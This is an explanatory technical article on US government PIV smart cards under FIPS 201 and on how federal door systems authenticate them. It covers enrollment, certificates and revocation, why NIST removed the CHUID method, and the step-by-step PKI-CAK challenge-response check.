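# FIPS 201 PIV Credentials and High-Assurance Physical Access in US Government Facilities

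## What a PIV card is and how an electronic door uses it

A Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card is the smart card that the United States government issues to its employees and contractors for entering federal buildings and logging in to federal computers. It is the size of a payment card, with the holder's photograph on the front and a chip that stores data and performs cryptographic calculations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the card in Federal Information Processing Standard 201, or FIPS 201. Agencies had issued millions of the cards by January 2022, according to NIST. Some agencies use their own names for the card, such as the Defense Department's Common Access Card.

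At a building entrance, the card works with a physical access control system (PACS), which consists of the readers, controllers, servers and locks that control who can enter. The PACS may only test that the card is genuine at one door, but also require the holder to type a PIN and put a finger on a sensor at another. These checks differ greatly in how well they show that the person at the door is the one the government issued the card to.

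### The 2004 directive and the standard

Older federal badges were usually issued for one site, so someone who worked at two sites typically needed two badges. According to NIST's *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access* (Ferraiolo, Mehta et al., 2018), many of these systems relied on a 26-bit number, with 8 bits for the site, 16 for the card and 2 to catch transmission errors. That allows 256 sites and 65,536 cards at each, far too few for the whole government, so two people at different sites could have the same number. Many of the cards were also easy to copy.

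On August 27, 2004, President George W. Bush ordered a common replacement for agencies' existing identification. *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-12* (2004), in the Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States, gave the Secretary of Commerce six months to publish a government-wide standard for "secure and reliable" identification, which had to meet four requirements. Issuers must verify each employee's identity by sound criteria. The identification must strongly resist fraud, tampering, counterfeiting and terrorist exploitation. It must allow rapid electronic authentication. Only officially accredited providers may issue it.

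Bush also wanted graduated criteria, from least to most secure, so that agencies could match the check to the risk, which is why the card supports several checks. Agencies had four months from the standard's publication to start a compliant program and eight months to require the new identification at doors and computers "to the maximum extent practicable", which left them considerable discretion.

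NIST published the first FIPS 201 in February 2005. FIPS 201-2, published in August 2013, required cards to carry a facial image and the key that lets a reader test a card without a PIN. The current version is FIPS 201-3, NIST's *Personal Identity Verification (PIV) of Federal Employees and Contractors* (2022). It allows supervised remote enrollment and withdraws the method in which a door relied on the card's number alone. NIST's policy is to review the standard within five years, so the next review is due around January 2027.

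The standard covers federal employees and contractors, including the employees of contracting firms, who need to enter federally controlled facilities or use federally controlled information systems. In practice, this means people who need long-term access. The IT Law Wiki's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12* traces that limit to a 2005 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, and notes that each agency decides, based on risk, whether to include "affiliates", who can include foreign nationals.

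Bush excluded identification associated with national security systems, a statutory term for systems used in intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons, or to handle classified information. The exclusion applies to the systems, so it does not bar the people who work on them from carrying a PIV card for other purposes.

### From job offer to card

Suppose the Commerce Department hires a chemist who has never worked for the government. An authorized official must first request a card for her. The department then opens a background investigation, at minimum Tier 1, which replaced the National Agency Check with Written Inquiries. The department may issue the card before the investigation is finished, as long as it is under way and the FBI's criminal history check has come back with a favorable decision.

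A working PIV card therefore does not prove that its holder's investigation is complete. Some cards have a certificate marker that shows whether the investigation was still open on the day of issue, but NIST is phasing the marker out. Agencies now record the investigation's status in their own personnel systems and in a central government database.

The next step, identity proofing, establishes that she is who she claims to be. She must appear in person at least once, either at the issuing office or at a remote station where a trained operator watches her on video for the whole session. She brings two original, unexpired documents of different types. One must come from a short list of stronger identification, such as a US passport, a military ID or a driver's license that meets the federal REAL ID rules. The other may be weaker, such as a Social Security card or a certified birth certificate.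 Trained staff examine the security features of both.

NIST's general rules for digital identity require more evidence at their highest level than the PIV document check does. FIPS 201 still claims that level, on the grounds that the federal background investigation makes up the difference. That argument is reasonable for a federal agency, but it would not apply to an organization that copied the document check without the investigation.

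The department takes her full set of fingerprints, normally all ten, for the FBI to search against its databases. The card also stores two fingerprints as templates, compact descriptions of the finger's pattern. Staff take a facial photograph and may take images of her irises. If enrollment runs over several visits, at each later visit they compare her fingerprints or other biometrics with those from an earlier one. Without that comparison, an applicant with a criminal record could send someone else to give the fingerprints for the FBI.

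An accredited issuer then produces the card. The head or deputy head of the department must have approved the issuing process in writing. At least two authorized people must take part, so that one corrupt official cannot issue a card to the wrong person. Before handing it over, the issuer compares the chemist's live biometrics with the enrolled record. If the comparison fails, she must again show two identity documents, and an operator compares her face with the photograph printed on the card.

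The card is valid for at most six years. If she loses it, the department can issue another from her enrollment record after a biometric match, without repeating the identity proofing. The department must complete normal revocation of the lost card within 18 hours of her report, and NIST advises faster emergency procedures where 18 hours is too long. When she leaves federal service, the department collects and destroys the card if it can.

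### What the card carries

The front of a PIV card shows the holder's name, photograph, agency and affiliation, and the card's expiration date. A color code distinguishes employees (white), contractors (green) and foreign nationals (blue).

The chip communicates through metal contacts when the holder inserts the card in a slot, and through a contactless interface when she brings it within a few centimeters of a reader. Some cards also offer a "virtual contact interface", a protected radio channel that allows most of the operations otherwise reserved for the slot. What equipment can obtain from the chip depends on the interface and on whether the holder has entered her PIN.

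| On the chip | What it is for | When equipment can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder Unique Identifier (CHUID) | A signed record of the card's identifiers and expiration date | Either interface, no PIN |
| Card Authentication key and certificate | Testing that the card is genuine | Either interface, no PIN |
| PIV Authentication key and certificate | Testing the card and the holder together | Private key only after the holder unlocks the card; contact or virtual contact |
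| Two fingerprint templates, a facial image and, optionally, iris images | Comparison with the living person | After the PIN; contact or virtual contact |
| Digital signature and key management keys | Signing documents and setting up encryption | Contact or virtual contact; mandatory only for holders with a government email account |

The PIN has six to eight digits. The chip checks it and blocks further attempts after a set number of consecutive failures, which the agency chooses and which cannot exceed ten. On some cards, the chip can also compare fingerprints and accept a match in place of the PIN. NIST makes this feature optional, so a door that must work with every agency's cards cannot depend on it.

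Two of the identifiers matter most for doors. The Federal Agency Smart Credential Number, or FASC-N, begins with 14 digits that identify the agency, the system and the individual credential. The card UUID is a 16-byte number. Both identify the card rather than the chemist, so they change when she gets a replacement. An optional third identifier, the cardholder UUID, stays the same when her card is replaced.

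As the one exception to the standard contents, the head of a department may issue a small number of cards without the wireless or biometric features to employees who face particularly sensitive threats outside the contiguous United States. NIST prefers that agencies use other measures where they can, such as a switch that turns the radio off.

### Keys, signatures, certificates and revocation

Anyone can copy data that a card sends out freely, so the card relies on private keys to resist copying. A private key is a secret number inside the chip, mathematically paired with a public key that need not be secret. The chip signs data with the private key, and anyone who has only the public key can verify the signature but cannot produce one. The chip generates the PIV Authentication key itself and does not let anyone export it.

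A toy version of RSA, one of the signature methods that PIV cards use, shows how this works. Suppose the public key on the chemist's card is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the chip raises it to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 16. The equipment at the door, which does not have the private key, cubes the 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The signature is valid because this matches the number the equipment sent.

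With numbers this small, the scheme is not secure, because anyone who sees that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the 7. The cards that Ferraiolo and colleagues describe use a 2,048-bit number (617 decimal digits) in place of 33.

This arithmetic shows only that the card holds the private key that matches a certain public key. It does not show whose card it is, and a forger could generate a matching pair of keys. To identify the card, the issuing authority uses its own private key to sign a certificate, which states that the public key (33 and 3 in the toy case) belongs to the card with the chemist's FASC-N and expires on a given date. Equipment that has never read her card can verify that signature, then the signature of whoever certified the issuer, and so on up to an authority it already trusts. This process, called path validation, works across agencies because the authorities that certify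 PIV keys must all take part in one federal hierarchy.

Suppose the chemist leaves her card on a train. The chip still turns 4 into 16 and the issuer's signature on the certificate still verifies, so no calculation on the card can reveal the loss. The issuer has to revoke the certificate, or publicly declare it invalid, and the equipment at the door has to check for that revocation. It can download the issuer's list of revoked certificates or query an online service about this one. A system that does neither may keep accepting the lost card until the certificate expires. Even a system that checks can accept the card for a while, because the 18 hours begin only when she reports the loss.

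### Three kinds of proof

Evidence of identity falls into three authentication factors: something you have (the PIV card), something you know (the PIN) and something you are (a fingerprint or iris). Confidence in a person's identity rises with the number of factors the door checks.

Until revocation takes effect, anyone who finds a lost card can pass a door that tests only the Card Authentication key, because the test proves only possession of the card. NIST rates this check as giving "some confidence" in the holder's identity. A door that uses the PIV Authentication key with a PIN would stop a finder who doesn't know the PIN, and NIST rates this check as giving "high confidence". Adding a fingerprint comparison brings the total to three factors. NIST rates a guard's visual check of the photograph as giving "little or no confidence" and now discourages agencies from relying on it alone.

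A holder may complete several steps that count as only one factor. Ferraiolo and colleagues count an unattended fingerprint comparison as a single factor, even though the holder must present the card and enter a PIN before the reader can obtain the fingerprint record. This is probably because the comparison alone does not use a private key on the card. Failed checks do not count either, so presenting the card adds no factor if the equipment cannot validate the certificate.

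### From the card to the lock

The Security Industry Association's *RISE Resource 11* (2024) lists six parts of a basic electronic door: a credential, a reader, a locking device, a door position switch, a request-to-exit device and a controller. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's property and purchasing, divides a compliant federal system into three categories: the infrastructure, the PIV card readers and a certificate validation system. The validation system, which a basic door lacks, checks whether a certificate leads back to a trusted issuer and whether it has been revoked. GSA (2020) used this division in its ordering guide, and GSA's *Physical Access Control Systems (PACS) Customer Ordering Guide* (2025) keeps it.

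When the chemist holds her card to the reader outside her laboratory, the reader powers the chip and passes messages between it and the controller. The controller usually runs or supports the check, and the validation system supplies the certificate's status. If the door requires a PIN, she types it on a keypad, which NIST requires to be built into the reader. Once the check succeeds, the system takes an identifier, such as the FASC-N, from the validated certificate and looks for it in an access control list, which pairs identifiers with permissions. If she has permission for this door, the controller releases the lock.

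The door position switch reports whether the door is open, so the system can record an event such as "Door Forced Open" if the door opens without a release. The request-to-exit device signals that someone is leaving from the inside, so the system does not record an ordinary exit as a forced opening.

The chemist presents her card outside the area that the door protects, so people who have not yet been authenticated can reach the reader. The controller ideally sits on the secure side. Ferraiolo and colleagues note that typical older installations send only some 10 to 15 bytes from reader to controller, enough for a badge number. PIV checks require much more data and messages in both directions, so an agency may have to replace cable as well as readers. The servers and databases that support the door also need the same protections as any other government computer system, so GSA's *Physical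 Access Control Systems 101* tells agencies to design and run a PACS jointly with their physical security teams.

### Who is this, and may they enter?

FIPS 201 covers authentication, which establishes who is at the door. It leaves authorization, the decision whether to let that person in, to each agency. If the chemist visits an Energy Department laboratory, the equipment there can validate her card, confirm her PIN and match her fingerprint, but the door should stay locked unless someone at the laboratory has given her access.

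An agency can authorize people one at a time or by group. For example, it might open the main entrance of its headquarters to every valid card whose FASC-N begins with its own agency code, and keep individual lists for the rooms inside. Ferraiolo and colleagues advise agencies to store permissions in the facility's system and not on the cards, because permissions on an issued card are hard to update or withdraw. If the chemist loses her right to enter a laboratory, the laboratory can then remove her from its list at once, whether or not anyone revokes her card. However, a list that relies on the FASC-N or card UUID needs a new entry each time she gets a new card.

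The card's cryptography cannot ensure that the list is accurate. If an administrator forgets to remove a contractor whose project has ended, and the contractor still holds a valid card for other federal work, every check at the door will succeed and the lock will open. Ferraiolo and colleagues also do not cover intrusion detection, exits or monitoring people between access points, and they refer agencies to other sources for advice on authorization and protecting the facility itself.

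## The card number method (CHUID) and why it was removed

The simplest way to use a PIV card at a door is to read a number from it and look that number up. The number comes from the Cardholder Unique Identifier (CHUID), a signed record that any reader can obtain without a PIN, and the method is named after that record. NIST banned the method in January 2022 but still requires every card to carry the record.

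### How a CHUID door worked

When the chemist held her card to the reader at such a door, the reader requested the CHUID and the chip sent it by radio. The reader extracted an identifier, usually the FASC-N or part of it, and the controller looked it up on the access control list. The card never used a private key, so it sent the same data to every reader on every visit.

Ferraiolo and colleagues call the method "by nature fast" because the card only has to send stored data, whereas checking the private key requires the chip to do a calculation. The chemist also did not have to insert her card or type a PIN, which helps at a busy entrance.

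The method also suited older buildings. Many systems connect the reader to the controller with Wiegand, a slow, one-way protocol that lets the controller receive a number but not query the card. An agency could issue PIV cards, install compatible readers, and leave much of the older system in place. Adam Shane, a product manager at the access-control vendor AMAG Technology, explained in SecurityInfoWatch's *NIST creates new challenges for HSPD-12 access systems* that NIST allowed the FASC-N as a minimal solution because it knew some agencies could not handle very long identifiers or digital certificates.

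### When two cards look like one

The full FASC-N has 32 digits, but the first 14 are enough to identify a card. On the sample card used by Ferraiolo and colleagues, these digits are agency code 3728, system code 8377 and credential number 123456. The later fields can describe the person and the organization, but issuers may fill several of them with zeros, so door readers cannot reliably use them to tell cards apart.

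A system may match all 14 digits, only the agency code, or the agency and system codes together. Ferraiolo and colleagues rule out patterns that cut a field short. For example, a list entry that kept only the "37" of the agency code would match every agency code from 3700 to 3799. Rewriting all 14 digits in binary is harmless because it loses no information.

Older systems often had no room for all 14 digits, which take 47 bits in binary. The 26-bit badge format, for example, has only 16 bits for the card number. According to Shane, most older systems shortened the FASC-N to fit, so different cards could have the same number. NIST calls this an identifier collision.

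The following example is an illustration, since systems shortened numbers in different ways. Six digits allow a million credential numbers, from 000000 to 999999, but 16 bits allow only 65,536 values. Each value must therefore serve about 15 credential numbers. Suppose a controller keeps only the lowest 16 bits. The number 123456 needs 17 bits, and dropping the highest one subtracts 65,536:

123,456 − 65,536 = 57,920

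The controller now cannot distinguish card 123456 from card 057920. If card 057920 belongs to the chemist and opens her laboratory, card 123456 opens it too, and the log records her as the visitor. Thirteen other credential numbers, from 188992 to 975424, also reduce to 57920.

The risk grows with the length of the list. If a site has authorized 1,000 cards with 1,000 different shortened numbers, and the numbers on visitors' cards are spread evenly, a visitor's card has a 1,000 in 65,536 chance, or about 1.5 percent, of matching one of them. This calculation ignores the format's 8-bit site code, which could separate some of the cards but has only 256 possible values, while the agency and system codes together have 100 million possible combinations.

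A collision can happen without an attacker, and the visitor with the matching card may not know that it opens the door. The fault is in how the numbers are compared, so a door that checks a private key and then shortens the number has the same problem.

### Copying the data

A PIV card responds to any compatible reader that comes close enough, including one hidden in a briefcase. Secretly reading a card this way is called skimming. Ferraiolo and colleagues give a skimming range of at least 25 cm, citing a demonstration that Kirschenbaum and Wool published in 2006. An ordinary reader works at a few centimeters. The main limit on skimming is power, because the hidden reader has to supply the card's electricity through its magnetic field.

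Sniffing means listening while a card communicates with a legitimate reader. That reader powers the card, so the listener can be much farther away. Ferraiolo and colleagues report a distance of about 10 m but give no reference, so that figure is less certain than the one for skimming.

A shielded card holder prevents skimming while the card is inside, but it cannot prevent sniffing, because the chemist has to take the card out to open the door. Some cards can protect against sniffing by encrypting their exchange with the reader, but NIST made that feature optional. An attacker might also persuade her to hand over the card for a moment, and could then copy everything the PIN does not protect.

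The issuer's signature on the CHUID does not stop any of this. The issuer signs the record once and the signed data never change, so anyone who copies the CHUID also copies the signature, which remains valid on the copy.

Ferraiolo and colleagues call the result a partial clone. It has the CHUID and perhaps the card's certificates, so it passes a CHUID check wherever the chemist has access. It lacks her private keys, which the chip never releases, so it fails at any door that tests one. The attacker cannot change the FASC-N or extend the expiration date without invalidating the signature.

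Databases of CHUIDs create a similar danger, because someone with a complete record can make a clone that opens a CHUID door. Ferraiolo and colleagues strongly recommend that facilities not store complete CHUIDs. A facility can instead store the identifiers it needs, or a hash, a short value computed from the record that can later confirm a match.

### Invented numbers and lost cards

A door that checks the signature can at least detect a CHUID that no issuer signed, but for years the standard did not require this check. MacGregor, Mehta and colleagues (2008) noted that verification was "not required by FIPS 201" in *A Recommendation for the Use of PIV Credentials in Physical Access Control*, the first edition of NIST's guidance on PIV doors. They described CHUID checks without signature verification as an option that places no cryptographic requirement on the door system. That option must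 have appealed to agencies whose older equipment could not perform cryptography.

At a door that skipped the check, an attacker could use a counterfeit device to present invented numbers until one matched the list, without copying a genuine card. MacGregor and colleagues advised facilities to detect and block repeated failures and to set off an alarm.

They rated the CHUID used alone as comparable to the proximity cards then widely used, which were easy to copy. An agency could therefore have paid for smart cards, background checks and fingerprinting and still had roughly the same protection at the door as before. Shane drew a harsher conclusion from the same guidance: a FASC-N without a signature check does not count as even one authentication factor. His company sold access control systems, so he had a commercial interest in upgrades, but the reasoning is sound. Without a signature check,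 the system cannot distinguish a real record from an invented one, so a successful read is not evidence that the person is holding a PIV card.

Lost cards were a separate problem because a reader that obtains only the CHUID does not read the card's certificates, so it cannot check whether the issuer has revoked them. MacGregor and colleagues warned that each door system would go on accepting a lost card until someone removed the holder from that system. If the chemist had access to four sites with separate systems, an administrator at each site had to remove the chemist.

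The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security did not always terminate card access for people who had left, according to Biometric Update's *NIST updates federal PIV standards to better align with FIPS 201*. The auditors could not determine how often this happened because the department's records were incomplete.

### Why NIST did not repair the method

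Two of these faults had obvious fixes. A door could check the issuer's signature and compare all 14 digits. The table shows what each fix achieves by itself.

| What someone presents | If the door checks the signature | If the door compares all 14 digits |
|---|---|---|
| An invented CHUID | Refused | Accepted if the number is on the list |
| A genuine card whose shortened number matches another card's | Accepted | Refused |
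| A copy of an authorized card's CHUID | Accepted | Accepted |
| A revoked card that is still on the list | Accepted | Accepted |

The problem in the last row has a partial remedy. Ferraiolo and colleagues advise facilities to validate a card's certificate when they register it and at least once a day afterward, so that the system can deactivate a revoked card without waiting for an administrator.

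That does nothing about copies. The chemist still has her card after someone skims it, so she has no reason to report it and the issuer has no reason to revoke it. If a card is authenticated by fixed data it sends, anyone who has that data can send it too. The door has to test something the card never sends, so NIST chose a check of the card's private key as the replacement.

### Thirteen years from warning to removal

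MacGregor and colleagues already recommended the private-key check "to the greatest extent practical" in November 2008. They accepted the CHUID method only at a door between two areas of the same security level, if neither was in the most sensitive category, or at the outer entrance to a facility, if a guard also inspected the card.

NIST could hardly have banned the method then, because the Card Authentication key, which lets a door reader check a card without a PIN, was still optional. Doors that required the key would have rejected valid cards that lacked it. Shane noted that readers able to use the key had only recently come on the market.

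In August 2013, FIPS 201-2 made the key mandatory. Doors that still used the CHUID method now had to verify the signature and trace it to a trusted issuer. The revision also lowered the method's rating to "little or no" assurance of identity and deprecated it, so agencies could continue to use it but should phase it out. Deprecating the method makes sense even with the signature check, because the check cannot detect a copy.

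Cards issued under the previous version remained valid for up to five years, and some of them had no Card Authentication certificate. As late as June 2018, Ferraiolo and colleagues wrote that only two methods worked with every PIV card. One required a PIN, and the other combined the CHUID with a guard's inspection. An agency that wanted quick contactless entry for every government cardholder still had no complete substitute for the CHUID. Ferraiolo and colleagues nevertheless told agencies that new systems must support other methods.

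FIPS 201-3 removed the CHUID method in January 2022. In NIST's usage, this means agencies must not use it, whereas they may still use a deprecated feature. The detailed card specification, *Interfaces for Personal Identity Verification Part 1* (Ferraiolo, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), also known as SP 800-73-5 Part 1, followed in July 2024. NIST lists the removal of the CHUID method among the major changes in that revision. To comply, agencies with older readers have to find the money to replace them.

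### The guard's inspection

NIST lost confidence in visual inspection over the same period. A guard who inspects a card properly compares the photograph with the holder's face, reads the expiration date and other printed details, and looks for the card's security features. Ferraiolo and colleagues point out that the result depends on the guard's training, skill and diligence. The holder may have grown a beard or changed hairstyle since the photograph was taken. Agencies also use different security features, so a guard at a building with many visitors would have to know all of them.

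A trained guard who looks closely would probably catch a printed counterfeit, but people often use cards as "flash passes" that get only a glance, and good scanners and card printers are easy to obtain.

In 2008, combining a guard with a CHUID reader made some sense because the guard would catch a partial clone on a blank card and the reader would catch a printed counterfeit with no working chip. But someone who could copy the CHUID and print a convincing card would pass both. The 2013 standard downgraded both visual inspection and the CHUID to "little or no" assurance, and NIST's *SP 800-116 Revision 1 High-level Change Summary* records that the 2018 guidance dropped the combination from its recommended methods.

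FIPS 201-3 deprecates visual inspection as a stand-alone method, and NIST expects to remove that use in a future revision. Guards may still inspect cards alongside an electronic check. Biometric Update's account of the 2024 changes could be misread to mean that NIST had removed visual inspection as well.

### Why the record is still on every card

The CHUID remains mandatory because other checks depend on it. When a door compares the chemist's fingerprint with the one stored on her card, the system can take the card's expiration date from the CHUID, because the fingerprint record does not include it. The CHUID also normally holds the certificate that the system needs to verify the issuer's signature on the fingerprint record. The CHUID is also the only place on the card for the optional cardholder UUID, which stays the same when she gets a new card.

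The CHUID can also save time at a door that tests a private key. The reader gets an identifier from the first part of the CHUID, and the system uses that identifier to find the certificate it stored when the chemist registered her card, so the card doesn't have to send the certificate again. The identifier then works like a user name. The system uses it to determine whose key to test, and the card still has to pass the test.

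## A door that checks the card's private key, step by step

PKI-CAK, a test of the Card Authentication key on the chip, replaces the CHUID method. PKI stands for public key infrastructure, the system of keys, certificates and issuers behind the test. The chemist still holds her card to the reader and types nothing. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend PKI-CAK for doors that need only one authentication factor. It is the only contactless method they list that gives at least "some" confidence in the holder's identity and uses only features every card must have.

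Under FIPS 201-3, NIST's *Personal Identity Verification (PIV)*, the door system reads the card's certificate, validates it, sends the card a challenge, receives the signed response, verifies the signature, and checks the access control list for an identifier from the certificate. Ferraiolo and colleagues put certificate validation after the signature check. Either order is safe as long as the lock stays closed until every step has succeeded.

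### Reading the certificate

The reader first obtains the card's Card Authentication certificate and an identifier for the card. The certificate contains the card's public key, FASC-N and card UUID, and it expires no later than the card.

If the card supplies no certificate and the system has none on file, the system has no public key to check the card with, and the door stays locked. This stops a printed counterfeit with no working chip, but not a partial clone, which can contain an exact copy of the certificate even though NIST forbids issuers from publishing these certificates on the open internet.

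### Challenge and response

The system then generates a random string for this visit only and sends it to the card as a challenge. The chip signs the string with its private key, and the reader or controller verifies the signature with the public key from the certificate.

The challenge has to be new each time because someone nearby may be recording the exchange. In the toy version of RSA from the first section, the chemist's public key was 33 and 3, her private key was 7, and her card answered the challenge 4 with the signature 16. Suppose an eavesdropper recorded that 16. On the chemist's next visit, the system sends 5. Her card raises 5 to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 14. The system cubes 14 to get 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, so the signature is valid. If the eavesdropper plays back the 16, the same calculation gives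 4 instead of 5, so the door stays locked.

The toy system has only 33 possible challenges, so the recording would work again before long. Real challenges are long enough that a repeat is extremely unlikely if the system generates them properly.

A partial clone fails this step every time because it lacks the private key. A genuine card can also fail, for example if the chemist pulls it away too soon or interference disrupts the radio link, but she can try again.

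This check assumes that nobody else has the private key. The card never exports it, but the key may not have been created there. NIST requires a PIV Authentication key to be generated on the card, but lets the issuer generate a Card Authentication key in other approved equipment and then load it. In that case, a copy has existed outside the card at least briefly, and every door that accepts the card depends on the issuer having protected and erased it.

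### Path validation

The certificate could still be a forgery, so the system has to trace it to an issuer it trusts. The General Services Administration's guide *Path Discovery and Validation* describes this as associating the certificate with a trust anchor and confirming that it is valid for use. A trust anchor is an authority whose public key someone has already installed in the system through a trusted process, such as a direct copy from another device.

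Suppose a federal root authority has certified the Commerce Department's issuer, and that issuer has certified the chemist's card. The door system starts by using the root's public key to verify the signature on the issuer's certificate. It then uses the public key in that certificate to verify the signature on the chemist's certificate. It also checks the validity dates and revocation status of each certificate in the chain. If the system does not have the issuer's certificate, it first has to find it, which is the "discovery" in the guide's title. NIST requires issuers to publish the certificates that other authorities have issued to them so that systems can find them.

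The system should also check the certificate's type. Each type of PIV certificate includes an identifier for the policy the issuer followed, and NIST advises agencies to configure their systems with the policies they trust. Otherwise, a system might accept a certificate that leads back to the federal root but that the issuer meant for something other than opening doors.

Ferraiolo and colleagues use a fingerprint door to show what happens if a system skips path validation. An impostor forges a fingerprint template and a CHUID, both signed by a phony certification authority. The impostor's finger matches the forged template and the signatures verify against the phony authority's key, so the door accepts the card.

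Skipping path validation would also defeat PKI-CAK. An impostor's card could hold a key pair and a certificate from the phony authority bearing the chemist's FASC-N. The card would sign every challenge correctly because its private key matches its certificate. It would fail only when the door tried to trace the certificate to a trust anchor. A door that tests the private key but skips path validation is in one respect easier to fool than a CHUID door that checks signatures properly, because the impostor needs only the chemist's FASC-N, not a copy of a signed record.

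### Two ways to check for revocation

Path validation also has to catch genuine cards that their issuers have cancelled. The door system can search a downloaded certificate revocation list or check one certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). NIST requires issuers to provide both for PIV certificates, and each certificate contains the addresses where a system can find them.

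According to *Network Ports and Protocols*, part of a General Services Administration guide to PIV, revocation lists range from a few kilobytes to over 30 megabytes and expire after 6 to 18 hours. Downloading 30 megabytes could keep the chemist waiting at the door, so the system has to fetch the list in advance. It can then check any number of cards without a network connection, but it can't detect later revocations until it downloads a new list.

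An OCSP query is small, but it needs a working connection to the status service, and Ferraiolo and colleagues warn of a noticeable delay. The answer may also be hours out of date, because NIST requires issuers to update their OCSP services only as often as they issue revocation lists. OCSP does not remove the need for revocation lists, because the certificate authorities between the root and the card do not have to offer it for their own certificates.

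The door must refuse a card whose certificate has been revoked. A stolen card would otherwise pass every step, so PKI-CAK relies on revocation to stop a thief from using one. The door must also refuse a card whose certificate it cannot validate, so a site that queries the issuer on every visit could lock everyone out when its network connection fails. Sites therefore have a strong practical reason to store status information locally.

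### The access list

The system now looks up the certificate's FASC-N or card UUID in the access control list. This step keeps a genuine federal employee out of the chemist's laboratory if they don't have permission to enter.

The system should take the card identifier from the certificate whose key the card has just used. If it takes the identifier from another record, such as the CHUID, it has to confirm that the certificate contains the same one. Otherwise a device could combine one person's genuine key with a copy of another person's CHUID, pass the signature test as the first person, and enter with the second person's permissions.

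### Registering cards in advance

A facility can do much of this work before the chemist reaches the door by registering her card at a security office or a self-service kiosk. The registration station reads her certificate, traces it to a trust anchor, checks that it hasn't been revoked, and sends a challenge to confirm that the card holds the private key. It then stores the certificate in the system's database along with any permissions she has.

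On later visits the system uses the stored certificate, so the card only has to send an identifier and sign a new challenge.

Ferraiolo and colleagues strongly recommend registration but do not require it. They allow a site to evaluate an unfamiliar card when it arrives, for example at an entrance open to all federal employees, but advise against this because of the delay. They suggest instead that visitors from other agencies register once at a kiosk near the entrance, before approaching the door.

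Stored certificates can go out of date. An issuer may revoke the certificate on the chemist's card and replace both the certificate and its key while the card remains valid. If the laboratory's system still has the old certificate, her card's signature will not match the old public key and the door will reject her. Ferraiolo and colleagues tell agencies to prepare for this case. When the stored certificate fails, the system could, for example, read the certificate from the card again and validate the new one before relying on it.

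A server called a caching status proxy regularly checks whether each registered certificate has been revoked, stores the results, and passes them to the controllers. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend checking at least once every 24 hours and protecting the stored results against tampering, since someone who could change them could keep a stolen card working.

Most modern controllers keep operating when they lose contact with the central server, which prevents people from being locked out. But a disconnected controller cannot receive new revocations, so a lost card may still open that controller's doors after the proxy has received the revocation.

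### A card lost at 09:00

Suppose the chemist loses her card at 09:00 on Monday and reports it that morning, and the issuer revokes its certificates at noon. Her laboratory's proxy refreshes its cache daily at 02:00. The laboratory's doors treat the card as valid until 02:00 on Tuesday, so anyone who finds it can use it for 17 hours after the loss. Three of those hours pass before the revocation, and the other 14 before the proxy refreshes its cache.

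Everyone in this example followed the rules. The issuer acted much faster than the 18 hours NIST allows after a report, and the cache refreshed within 24 hours. A slower sequence could also comply. If the chemist reports the loss at 09:00 on Monday and the issuer takes the full 18 hours, the revocation comes at 03:00 on Tuesday, an hour after the cache refreshes. The card then works until the next refresh at 02:00 on Wednesday, 41 hours after her report.

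Agencies can configure most proxies to refresh more often. With refreshes at 02:00, 08:00, 14:00 and 20:00, the card in the first example would stop working at 14:00, five hours after the loss. Checking online at each visit would shorten the gap to three hours. These figures assume that the issuer's list or status service shows the revocation immediately.

No status check can shorten the first three hours, because the issuer has not yet revoked anything, but the laboratory's own staff can. If the chemist calls them at 09:30 and they remove her card from the access list, the finder has only half an hour to use it there. Ferraiolo and colleagues mention such local measures as a supplement to revocation, but these measures take effect only in that site's system.

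An agency therefore has to decide how long it can tolerate a lost card still opening each door. Ferraiolo and colleagues suggest considering online checks wherever an agency needs the latest status, and for entry to Exclusion areas, the most sensitive of the three zones in their guidance. A daily refresh seems adequate for an office lobby with a guard but is harder to justify for an unattended door that relies on PKI-CAK alone.

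### What makes the check slow

A CHUID door only had to receive stored data. For PKI-CAK, the chip has to start up, test itself, calculate a signature and send it, all on power from the reader. Ferraiolo and colleagues call the method "computationally expensive" and devote an appendix to speeding it up. They identify the sources of delay but do not give times in seconds for either method, so readers can't tell how much time each fix would save.

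They start with the card, which takes part in four of the six steps. Issuers should consider speed when they buy card stock, and should consider replacing RSA keys with elliptic-curve keys, which generally sign faster. The 2018 guidance allowed either a 2,048-bit RSA key or a P-256 elliptic-curve key. A signature from that RSA key is 256 bytes, while a P-256 signature is 64 bytes before formatting. Some of the quantum-resistant signatures covered in a later section are much larger.

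A door system that accepts cards from every agency has to support all the permitted key types, because the door's operator does not choose the key on a visitor's card. A laboratory could therefore issue fast cards to its own staff and still have visitors whose cards take longer to check.

The reader also affects the card's speed. A chip that gets too little power from the reader's magnetic field runs slowly, and poor installation can reduce that power and cause interference. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend having government-qualified service providers install, test and tune the readers. Agencies should also show people how to hold their cards, perhaps with a picture on the reader.

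The cable between the reader and the controller can be the hardest part to fix. Many older systems use a one-way Wiegand connection, so the controller cannot send a challenge to the card. The reader has to run the test itself, and readers tend to have very little processing power.

With fast two-way wiring, the controller can store the certificates, generate the challenge and verify the signature, while the reader passes messages to and from the card. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend moving each step to whichever component can do it most efficiently. Moving this work to the controller should also improve security, because strangers can reach the reader more easily than the controller. If the reader verifies the signature and sends only a card number, the controller has to rely on both the reader and the cable.

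Many recent installations already have cable with enough capacity, so those agencies don't have to replace it, and some vendors can add PIV support through software or firmware updates. An agency with an older building has to assess the wiring first. In the meantime, registering cards in advance reduces the data the reader has to get from each card.

### SYM-CAK and SM-AUTH

Two other contactless methods make the card prove that it holds a secret key. NIST rates both "some confidence", the same as PKI-CAK, but neither works with every card.

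SYM-CAK uses a secret symmetric key that the card and the door system share. The system sends a challenge, the card encrypts it with the key, and the system decrypts the response with its own copy and compares the result with the challenge. Every facility that accepts the card therefore needs a copy of the key, and anyone who steals that copy could imitate the card. A PKI-CAK system stores only public keys, which a thief can't use to imitate the card. Ferraiolo and colleagues consider SYM-CAK suitable only where the agency that runs the door also issued the card. NIST deprecated the method in 2022 and may remove it.

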